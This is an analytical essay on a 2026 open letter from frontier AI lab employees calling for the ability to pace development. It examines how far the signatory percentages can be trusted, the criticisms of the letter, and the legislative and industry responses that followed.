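By the evening of 28 July, people were already calculating percentages. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask:

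| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The statement had been public for less than a day, and the 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's who had not signed it may still have agreed with it.

The share of employees who sign is the share who agree multiplied by the fraction of those who get around to signing. If half of Anthropic's staff agreed and one in five of them signed on the first day, 10% of staff would have signed. If only 12% agreed and about four in five of them signed, the figure would also be about 10%. The number of signatures alone is therefore not enough to estimate how many employees agree.

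The staff totals are also rough because Trask took them from LinkedIn, where some people have no profile and others haven't updated theirs since changing jobs. The totals include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, so the shares are a poor guide to the views of the people who train models. The row for Google DeepMind has a bigger problem. The signatories gave their employer as Google, and at least one worked in its cloud business, but the staff total of 10,219 is far too low for all of Google and presumably covers only DeepMind. The true share could therefore be lower than 1.9% for DeepMind, because the count of signatories includes Google employees from outside it, and for Google as a whole, because the total leaves out most of its staff.

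The signatory counts are less of a concern. Trask searched the web page for each company's name, which could double-count people who also left a comment. But his count for Anthropic is only 13 higher than the one in akrolsmir's copy, and using the lower count reduces the share from 9.8% to 9.6%.

Recruitment probably mattered more. thezvi had the impression that the organisers focused on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If so, the famous signatures show that concern reaches the top of these companies, but they are weak evidence about junior engineers, many of whom may never have been invited to sign.

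Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's. This might be because its staff are more worried, as one would expect at a company that recruits people by promising to be careful. More of them may also have heard about the statement or felt comfortable signing it after their chief executive did.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. He objected to its opening, which says only that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain machines that improve themselves, and wanted the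 signatories to ask for an option to stop.

thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording. People who want a slowdown now and people who hope never to need one could both sign, and the word "stop" would have driven many of them away. That is probably right, and it explains how the organisers got so many signatures in a day. It also means that each signature reveals less about what the person wants. The organisers of the 2023 letter had the opposite problem, because they made a precise demand that many of their own signatories did not believe in.

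Other critics suspected the signatories' motives. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that a start-up can't, so strict rules may protect them from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. Warnings about AI's power can also work as advertising. Robert O'Callahan, who signed as an engineer at Google, answers these charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if so many insiders were really this worried.

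His evidence is relevant to engineers' motives but not to the effects of the rules they support, because a sincere engineer can still support a rule that happens to benefit her employer. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI evidently saw this danger, since he called his endorsement "conflicted" and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

In October, reporters obtained a draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This supports the charge of self-interest, but critics usually expect a company to seek rules too strict for its competitors, and the concern here was that Anthropic would get rules too weak to constrain it.

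O'Callahan also responds to the objection that China would never cooperate. He accepts that an agreement would be very difficult and would need reliable verification, but thinks China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. He adds that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. That is a little optimistic, because a company could keep publishing one model while secretly training a better one.

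### What followed, and what the statement caused

Some of what followed was already under way before the statement came out on 28 July, so the statement cannot have caused it. Two members of Congress had published a draft bill on advanced AI by 4 June, before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports, followed on 23 July.

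On 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies soon supported the call for a slowdown.

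Amodei borrowed the statement's title and linked to it in his essay, so it clearly influenced his wording. But he had signed the statement himself, and he attributes his change of mind to the OpenAI incident and the faster progress since the summer. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that the resignation prompted the essay.

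Washington moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is closer to the international effort requested by the signatories who want AI development slowed, although a hotline cannot itself slow development.

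On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still rejected a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

Within days, Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let a federal AI centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

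The two versions of the FRONTIER Act show how hard it is to identify the statement's effect. In July the bill's sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state laws, but the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The signatories had not mentioned state laws, so they probably had little to do with this change. A more likely cause is the November election, which gave Democrats control of both houses from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders had joined calls for legislation and that voters were unhappy about AI.

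The statement more plausibly influenced the pacing provision in the SAFE AI Act, which resembles what the signatories wanted. It may have helped by making the idea respectable. A commenter on thezvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers said such public signals give policymakers "cover" to act, as Reiner had hoped the 2023 letter would do for companies. But Amodei's essays, the OpenAI incident and the election also came before the draft, and any of them could have had the same effect. An earlier draft without the provision, or a sponsor's account of why it was added, would be stronger evidence.

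The draft has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the statement in July, he wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion was plausible within two years.
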